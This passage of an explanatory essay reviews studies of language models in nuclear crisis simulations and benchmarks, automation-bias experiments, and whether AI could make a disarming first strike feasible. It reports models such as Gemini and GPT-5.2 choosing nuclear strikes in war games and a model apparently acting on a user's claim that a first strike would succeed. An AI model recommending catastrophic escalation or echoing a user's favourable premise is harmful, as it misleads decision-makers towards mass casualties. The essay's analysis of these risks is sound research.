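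| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, but accidents turned both into all-out war.

Reporting the share of games with nuclear use also makes it sound more frequent than it was. The average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include one, and with a 10 per cent chance, 96 per cent of games would. Payne counted 28 choices of 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of the 658 decisions, or 11 per cent.

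The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding. Their mildest action was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times.

### How well the models predicted each other

Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 50 points. By that standard, Claude was accurate 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent. The standard is lenient at the most important threshold, between conventional and nuclear action. All-out conventional war is at 100 and the first nuclear signal at 125, so a model that predicted all-out conventional war would still count as accurate if its opponent sent a nuclear signal instead.

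The models did not share a bias towards optimism. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. Payne reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points in all three models, but he averaged only the turns on which a model underestimated its opponent, so the figure was bound to be positive.

Some of the worst errors came just before a defeat. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and the threat gained GPT-5.2 enough territory to win. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and accidents turned its choices into all-out war.

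Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models also tended to treat an opponent's accident as deliberate aggression, and none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

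GPT-5.2 also escalated much further under a deadline. It reached 450 or above in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six open-ended games. If the deadline made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

The deadlines may not explain all of this change, because some of the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening than the open-ended ones. In one, the enemy wanted to overthrow the government, and in another it seemed to be hours from a nuclear attack. Payne's best evidence that deadlines matter is a contest over mineral deposits, in which national survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 still reached 450 or above in both of its games. On the last turn of one, it wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used a nuclear weapon and won.

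### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne ran a few long games, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models short questions a very large number of times. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI.

Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and there were 25 each about arms control, about stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and about whether to acquire them. The team put real countries into the scenarios and varied some sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear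 use:

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
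| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of each model's answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model's most common answer was not to escalate.

GPT-5.2, which was in both tests, almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark but reached 450 or above in nine of Payne's 14 games. The benchmark asked one question at a time and kept no score, whereas Payne's game ran for many turns and rewarded escalation with territory. A model's restraint in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of restraint in another.

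How readily a model escalated didn't predict how it handled other nuclear questions either. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Across all the models, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was expected, because the team shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers partly random. A model that gave its usual answer to every question 84 or 85 per cent of the time would also give the same answer in all five runs on about 43 per cent of questions. But staff who ask only once can't tell whether they have received the usual answer. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers were to prompts that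 it answered differently in another run.

How often the models chose a nuclear option varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they did so 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option 55 per cent of the time for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States.

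Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models sometimes mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But if a model exaggerates these differences, American staff who used it to play both sides of a war game would see a restrained United States facing a reckless enemy. That could strengthen the case for striking first, as with the KGB's program.

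Framing had a smaller effect. The team tested it by adding one sentence calling the situation a threat to the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. The sentence about survival never appeared without one about a nuclear strike, so the test can't separate their effects.

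### Earlier studies and objections to the method

Two studies from 2024 began much of this work. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. Payne writes that the models in that study also did not properly account for differences between opponents.

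Neither of the newer tests included human players, so they don't show whether people would have escalated less. Payne compares his models with the leaders who have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders risked real deaths and were not competing for points. Jensen and colleagues want future researchers to give experts the same scenarios, although they expect the experts to disagree sharply.

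The tests may also not measure a stable tendency. A separate study by Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in military crises when the researchers reworded a prompt or ran it again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Jensen and colleagues repeated every question because answers can vary between runs, but all their prompts were in English. Payne's 21 games are more exposed to this problem. If a model often changes its answer to a single question, a game with dozens of decisions could end very differently when played again.

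The answer options and instructions given to a model can also push it towards escalation. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed across all four subjects included a nuclear element. Some of Payne's scenarios included warnings to leaders that backing down would make allies defect or rivals grow bolder, which may help explain why no model conceded anything.

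In response to the charge that his Cold War setting steered the models, Payne points out that each model played both sides and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the setting did not dictate every choice, but the scoring could still have pushed all three models towards escalation, since they played by the same rules.

Both papers also contain errors. Payne writes that 12 comeback victories made up 35 per cent of games, but 12 of 21 games is 57 per cent, and his table lists eight such victories. Jensen and colleagues print a sample question that lists the conventional threat twice and omits the nuclear threat, although Gemini's reply shows that the nuclear threat was available. These are probably mistakes in writing up the results, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between models.

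The results also apply only to the versions tested. Newer models are now in use, including the version of ChatGPT that Khaitan and colleagues tested on mathematics. They may be more or less restrained than their predecessors, and neither paper includes a way to predict which.

### A choice to escalate or a belief in victory?

These tests measure whether a model chooses to escalate, but they show much less about whether it falsely believes that a nuclear war can be won. Neither team asked a model for its probability of winning. Payne's models predicted their opponent's next action before choosing their own, so they never had to predict how an opponent would respond to a nuclear strike, the forecast that the stopping test depends on.

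A model can choose to use nuclear weapons without expecting to win if it considers conceding almost as bad as disaster. In the first section's example, conceding was worth −10 and disaster −1,000, so fighting made sense only above a 99 per cent chance of success. If a scenario says that defeat would mean the end of the state, conceding might be worth −900, and fighting would make sense above a 10 per cent chance. GPT-5.2's argument that the only alternative was certain defeat follows the same reasoning, so it may reflect how bad the model considered defeat rather than optimism about nuclear war.

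Payne also quotes reasoning in which models did predict success. GPT-5.2 predicted that a set of tactical nuclear strikes would force a halt without immediately provoking attacks on homeland targets. Claude predicted that a threat against cities would put pressure on its opponent to withdraw. Predictions that an opponent would give way usually failed in the tournament. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions of any kind, including signals. After choices of 450 or above, they did so in four of 28 cases, by one of Payne's counts.

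Claude made the clearest false forecast of victory in the game it lost after leading on turn 11. It wrote that it was "close to total victory" and that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. But Payne selected these passages from about 780,000 words of output and did not count how often the models predicted victory. The reasons the models gave may also not match how they reached their choices, as with any language model.

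The game's rules complicate the question further because they made nuclear war winnable. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory whether or not its opponent gave way. An all-out nuclear attack ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Only territory decided the winner. Lost forces and dead civilians did not count, so a side could win with its cities in ruins. A model that expected to win by escalating might therefore have been right about the game, even though the same belief would be disastrous in a real war.

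One of Payne's scenarios told both leaders that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In that scenario, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4. Because the scenario supplied the belief, this is poor evidence that Gemini had formed a false belief of its own, but it suggests that a model may act on a user's claim that a first strike would succeed, a danger similar to sycophancy. In another game, Claude received the same claim, noted that the intelligence had significant gaps, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

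In the benchmark's sample question, Chinese conventional attacks had destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons but advised against a first strike, because using them could start an exchange nobody could control.

A simulation by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, comes closer to testing forecasts. Its researchers had GPT-5.1 play out scenarios based on a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon, under different nuclear postures. They ran each scenario 100 times and varied assumptions such as how well alliances held together, how much risk leaders would accept and how strong each side's conventional forces were. This design could show which assumptions lead a model to predict victory, but the researchers would still need an independent way to check the prediction. None of these tests asked a model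 whether the attacker would win a fictional war whose outcome could be settled by arithmetic, so it remains unknown how often a language model would wrongly report a victory.

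## Would leaders believe an estimate that was too favourable?

A false estimate of victory does harm only if someone acts on it. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternatives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A planner who distrusted all software would ignore its warnings as well as its false estimates of victory.

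Good performance can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose planning software has counted an enemy's missile trucks correctly every week for five years. Its users have good reason to trust the next count, but they might also trust its forecast that the enemy would surrender, even though its forecasts of that kind have never been tested.

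### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, from a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

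The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer by looking at the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the team counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

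The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the adjustment, which also allowed for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a machine or a person made no significant difference. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

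Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The team counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. A cadet who was right at first and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

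The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Fewer than half the cadets invited took part. The team thinks West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but says it can't prove this.

### A false warning of a North Korean attack

For an undergraduate thesis, a student tested 113 people for automation bias in simulated nuclear crises. The set-up resembled the situation of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report what turned out to be a false alarm of an American attack. Participants went through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model, but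 that the student had manipulated.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's "AI" gave sensible assessments throughout, while the other's gave one clearly unreasonable warning. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the "AI" put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

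| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the effect would depend on about eight extra launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the study tested the effect in only one crisis. No group had a human adviser, so people might have trusted a reliable person just as much. Listening to an adviser with a perfect record was also not clearly irrational, although the record covered only four cases.

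Participants in the experiment tended to launch when they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61 per cent, but nobody asked them whether they expected to win. The experiment suggests that a machine can persuade people that they are about to be attacked. No one has tested whether it could equally persuade them that a first strike would succeed.

### From cadets to heads of state

Neither experiment included senior officers or political leaders. The West Point result is the better guide to how trained staff might treat advice they can check, as the cadets could by looking at the aircraft's wing. Officers would have no such way to check a prediction that an enemy would surrender. The North Korean test is closer to a nuclear crisis, but its participants were less like the people who would handle one.

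Automation bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because people may check advice more carefully when they know millions of lives are at stake. In a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players in leadership roles delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. But the bias could also be stronger, because stress and overload make people rely more on machines. A real system might also have worked well for years and draw on thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read.

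Senior officials can still judge uncertainty badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied about 2,000 national security officials and found widespread overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it, but the study also found that most national security organisations don't systematically collect the data needed to identify and correct such errors.

A head of state might never use the software. Staff would summarise its output in a briefing, and the leader would have to decide whether to trust the briefer. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns in a 2025 paper that even the layout and wording of a system's output could influence leaders' choices. It also notes that in France, Russia and the United States one person can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. A collective decision gives more people a chance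 to object, but a group can also share a mistake. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, says that such biases appear to get worse in groups, organisations and states.

Staff can rely too much on an AI system even if none of them is personally biased towards trusting it. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation's standing procedures might require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer would then have to break a rule to voice doubts about the estimate.

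### McDermott's four biases

Leaders make their own errors when they interpret an estimate. Rose McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, describes four of these errors in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* and expects AI to make them worse.

Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they are wrong. Weather forecasters learn to correct this when predicting rain because they make many predictions and soon see the results, but leaders get almost no such feedback on nuclear crises. McDermott argues that overconfidence is especially likely when nobody knows how a technology will perform. She gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its early promoters thought its problems were manageable, but crashes later killed more than 60 people.

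The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take and what they will cost. People think about the steps ahead and neglect how similar projects turned out. McDermott gives the example of Vladimir Putin expecting the war in Ukraine to last three days. People make this mistake much less when judging someone else's plans, so an outsider might notice that a plan is unrealistic when the planners do not. Enthusiasm for new technology can add to the error, because early users often overestimate what it will do for them.

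The illusion of validity is the tendency to trust a prediction too much because the evidence forms a coherent story. McDermott describes a 1989 study in which Scott Plous found that people thought a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. That is impossible, since nuclear wars of any kind include those that follow such a conflict. By her reasoning, advocates of a new technology will convince others more easily if they can tell a clear story about its benefits.

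Because leaders need to justify their decisions, they give most weight to the value that is easiest to defend, usually national security, and neglect the others. This is the prominence effect. A president might approve an attack because it would "protect our cities", without weighing the foreign deaths or the chance that retaliation would destroy those cities. McDermott fears that faster technology will leave leaders less time to notice what they have neglected.

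She claims that AI magnifies human biases, and she expects it to add time pressure, which pushes people towards quick, emotional judgement. Her argument about time is stronger, because AI does not simply copy its makers' mistakes. AI forecasters have matched some of the best human forecasters on questions with known outcomes, and the models in Payne's tournament did not share a bias towards optimism. Her evidence on leaders is also better than her evidence on AI, since most of the studies she cites did not involve AI. She does think AI could be useful for training leaders in simulated crises.

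### Confidence and attack in a war game

McDermott also worked on an experiment that linked overconfidence to attack. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported on 200 volunteers who had each played a national leader in a computer war game. Before playing, the volunteers predicted where they would rank among the 200. According to a New Scientist article reposted by Daily Kos, those who made unprovoked attacks had predicted 60th place on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war.

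If everyone had predicted their rank correctly, the average prediction would have been about 100, so even the peaceful players were too optimistic. Players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, and McDermott says the link between overconfidence and attack was especially strong among men.

The study supports the idea that people who expect to win are readier to fight. But Johnson's team measured the players' confidence without trying to change it. Aggressive people may also tend to be confident, without the confidence causing the aggression, in which case a favourable estimate might have little effect on a cautious leader. A better test for AI advice would randomly give players a high or low forecast of victory and compare how often they attacked. The players also risked nothing comparable to a nuclear war.

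### When both sides expect to win

Two governments can each receive a favourable estimate of the same war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would ever fight. War is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing on its likely result beforehand and saving the cost. One reason they may fail is mutual optimism, in which their expectations of victory are incompatible:

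- State A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over an island.
- State B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the same war.

The probabilities add up to 130 per cent, so at least one side is wrong. Suppose the island is worth 100 points to each state and a conventional war would cost each of them 10. A expects to gain 60 points by fighting and B expects 50, so no division of the island's value satisfies both. If they agreed that A's chance was 70 per cent, A would accept 60 points and B would accept 20, which would leave plenty of room for a deal. In general, no deal satisfies both sides when

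*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 > *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sides' estimates of their own chance of winning, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs each expects to pay, as fractions of the prize.

The left-hand side can never exceed 1, even if both sides are certain of victory. If each side expected a nuclear war to do it more damage than the island was worth, optimism about winning would not be enough to make them fight. They would also have to be optimistic about the damage, for example because each believed it could disarm the other. An AI estimate that greatly understated retaliation would therefore do more harm than one that only overstated the chance of taking the island.

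Fearon adds that a simple difference of opinion isn't enough to explain a war between rational states, because they could compare their evidence. They often don't, because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A's AI has learned to find B's submarines. If A explains how, B will change its routine. If A only announces that it can find them, B has reason to doubt it, since A would gain from the claim even if it were false. Secret AI estimates could widen the disagreement between the two sides in this way, though this extends Fearon's theory, which long predates such systems. McDermott, drawing on psychology, similarly concludes that conflict becomes more likely when each side believes its own technology is superior.

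Theorists disagree about whether mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that this explanation is incoherent, because a leader who sees that the enemy is also willing to fight should suspect that the enemy knows something, and become less optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that existing models already explain how such beliefs lead to war. For instance, a state unsure of its rival's strength may demand a lot, accepting some risk of war in return for a better settlement. Whoever is right, leaders would be wise to reason as Fey and Ramsay describe. If A's software gives B only a 5 per cent chance of winning and B prepares to fight anyway, A should consider whether B has information that is missing from the estimate.

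Governments A and B can both get high estimates of their chances of winning, and both estimates can be correct. This can happen if A's software assumes that A strikes first, B's assumes that B does, and striking first gives a large advantage. Each government then has a reason to strike before the other does.

### Vivid scenarios and the fear of nuclear war

Generative AI could make a favourable forecast more persuasive by turning it into a story. A president might see a simulated war instead of a probability, with maps, intercepted messages and a speech in which the enemy's leader accepts a ceasefire. Suppose the story depends on five events: the strike destroys the missile trucks, the submarines hold their fire, the enemy's president survives, his generals obey him, and he accepts the terms. If each event has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen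 is only about 33 per cent. Yet each event seems likely, and Plous's result suggests that the added detail may make the outcome seem more probable.

Repetition could have a similar effect. A staff that watches the enemy surrender in 100 simulated wars may come to treat surrender as normal, even if all 100 depend on the same guess about the enemy's president. SIPRI also warns that people may overestimate what a system can do because it is easy to talk to. These concerns are plausible, but they come from theory and from research on other kinds of judgement. None of the studies described here compared the reactions of leaders shown a vivid forecast of nuclear victory with those of leaders shown only a number.

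Fear of nuclear war may make leaders discount a favourable estimate, and history offers some support for this. In 1962 Kennedy's analysts concluded that the net balance after a general war would favour the United States, but he ended the Cuban missile crisis that year with a bargain. In the first section's example, fighting made sense only above a 99 per cent chance of success, and a leader may not believe any adviser who claims the odds are that good. McDermott worries that this restraint is weakening, because fewer people remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the images of their destruction come less readily to mind.

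Fear can also make leaders more willing to strike first. In the earlier calculation about Soviet fears of attack, a government that saw an even chance of being attacked needed only a 50 per cent chance of success to favour striking first. If an AI system gave a first strike a 70 per cent chance of success, a calm president would not order one, but a president who expected the enemy's missiles within the hour might.

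## Could AI change the real odds, or correct false hopes?

Two possibilities challenge the worry that AI will make nuclear war look winnable when it is not. AI might help a state find so many of an enemy's nuclear weapons that a disarming strike really could succeed, in which case a president who trusted a favourable estimate might not be mistaken. It might also make planners less optimistic by showing them how a plan they believed in would fail.

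### What a disarming strike would need

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. He lists six things the attacker would have to do:

- Prevent launch on warning, in which the enemy fires its missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands.
- Find and destroy the enemy's submarines within minutes.
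- Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
- Destroy its silos.
- Intercept any missiles that survive.
- Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Finding nearly all of the weapons is not enough. Suppose State B has ten missile submarines at sea, and State A has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. A then has only about a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten (0.95^10). To have a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, A would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If a submarine with 100 warheads escaped and A's defences stopped half of them, the other 50 would kill 40 million people at the rate used in earlier examples.

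The detections might not be independent. If A relies on a single clue, such as the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, it may find all the submarines or none. The chance of finding all ten could then be as high as 95 per cent. But B might be able to hide the whole fleet with one countermeasure, such as ordering its captains to sail deeper and more slowly.

### Searching for trucks and submarines

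AI is well suited to looking for missile trucks. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Countries also parade these trucks in public, which gives developers pictures for training image-recognition software. Such software could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

But the trucks keep moving after the software finds them. Suppose A knows exactly where a truck is when it launches a missile, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 50 kilometres an hour, the truck could by then be anywhere within 25 kilometres of that spot, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within five kilometres, A would need at least 25 warheads to cover that area. Pimpale writes that some submarine-launched missiles could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, in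 which case A would need at least three. B could respond by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area. Horowitz notes that A would also lose time passing the location to its missile crews, and that AI alone would not remove these delays.

Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimates that tracking mobile missile launchers continuously with radar satellites would take a fleet of at least 50, costing a few hundred billion dollars. It also finds that cheap countermeasures would work against the satellites. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty because they implicitly assumed that the enemy would operate its launchers badly.

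Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. According to Winter-Levy, modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. Pimpale would add satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which he says could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He would then use underwater drones to follow the submarines. Horowitz doubts that small drones could carry enough power or communicate well enough underwater to track submarines in real time.

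The two former American officials who spoke to ChinaTalk disagreed about this. McGuire thought it wasn't feasible to keep hiding a ship hundreds of feet long, and would not bet on doing so over the next five to ten years. Vaddi thought the oceans were not close to becoming transparent, but said that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

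Each of them has some historical support. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But Winter-Levy says the United States never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

### Decoys and deception

The side that hides its weapons can use AI too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and deterrence with Winter-Levy, cites his argument in the interview. Winter-Levy adds that Geist thinks some of the attacker's problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, but Winter-Levy is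 not sure he would go that far himself.

Deception is hard to overcome. Suppose B has 20 missile trucks and 180 decoys, and A's software classifies each vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it will identify 19 of the real trucks and mistake nine decoys for real ones. It has only about a 36 per cent chance of identifying all 20 trucks. A could set the software to treat any doubtful vehicle as real. If this raised the chance of recognising each real truck to 99.9 per cent, A would have a 98 per cent chance of identifying all 20. But if the software also flagged half the decoys, A would have to attack about 110 vehicles instead of 28.

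B could use its own AI to design decoys that fool image-recognition software, or to plan truck movements that follow no pattern. Cruder methods also work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention hanging netting over roads, driving at night or under cloud, and playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. They add that a country could disguise its missile tests so that an enemy's software learns from misleading data.

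Successful deception would lead A to overestimate its chances. If A's software classified a decoy as B's last submarine, it would report that A had found the entire fleet. A's government would then see a very high chance of success, even though the attack was certain to fail the disarming test.

### Lieber and Press against Glaser

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, make the best-known case that the real odds of a successful disarming strike are changing. They write that such strikes seemed impossible for most of the nuclear age because the superpowers' arsenals were large, scattered, and easy to hide and protect. In their view, new technology is making weapons harder to hide and protect, so an arsenal that is safe today may not stay safe. Their 2006 exchange model assumed that Russia's submarines and trucks were at their bases, but the newer argument also applies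 to forces that have dispersed. They advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at MIT, organised a project to examine such claims. Its papers cover mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Glaser's article introducing them, *The End of MAD?* (2025), has the same title as Lieber and Press's 2006 article. He concludes that the papers suggest American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". His reasoning is partly economic. He argues, in aVIew quoted by the online essay *Variable MADness*, that a major power can offset a rival's very large spending on offensive weapons with modest spending on its own retaliatory force.

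Lieber and Press's claim that hiding nuclear forces is getting harder is compatible with Glaser's claim that the United States will not gain much from it. Lieber and Press also say that more vulnerable states will need more capable retaliatory forces, so the US gain depends on whether the defender can respond quickly and cheaply enough. Glaser's argument is stronger for Russia and China, because an attacker would have to defeat silos, trucks and submarines together, each by a different method. SIPRI also expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but it cites Glaser's article for this, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

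Pimpale replies that AI could reverse the economics of missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which makes defence uneconomic. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the enemy had no such help, defence would cost less than attack. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, mainly by automating engineering and office work.

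Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale does argue that many components are cheap to make and expensive mainly because of testing and design. But even if satellites became cheaper, it would be no harder for the enemy to put netting over a road.

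A sudden advance that the enemy did not notice would be more dangerous. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the attacker an advantage faster than other states can adapt. Other countries could see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would probably have years to respond, but they might never learn that a rival's software had started to find trucks in images the rival already had. He and Lalwani think a very rapid advance in AI could give an attacker such a temporary advantage, although armed forces would still need time to test the new system and change their plans.

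Even then, a government would have no good way to tell a correct estimate from an equally confident wrong one. It could test the software by following some submarines in peacetime, but it could not rehearse destroying all of them at once while the enemy tried to hide them. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave, with complete certainty, the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

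### Smaller arsenals

The outlook is worse for countries with few nuclear weapons. SIPRI names India, North Korea and Pakistan as states whose smaller and less varied forces may become more vulnerable. For example, if A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile truck, independently of the others, it has a 77 per cent chance of destroying all five trucks in a small force, but less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all 100 in a large one.

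Missile defences widen the gap. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single long-range missile but do much worse against a barrage. Suppose each truck carries one warhead, and A's defences stop 80 per cent of the warheads that survive the first strike. Each warhead then has a 1 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.2) of surviving the strike and getting past the defences. A has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding all retaliation from the small force, but only a 37 per cent chance with the large one. These figures overstate A's chances, because a defence that faces many missiles at once would stop a smaller share of them.

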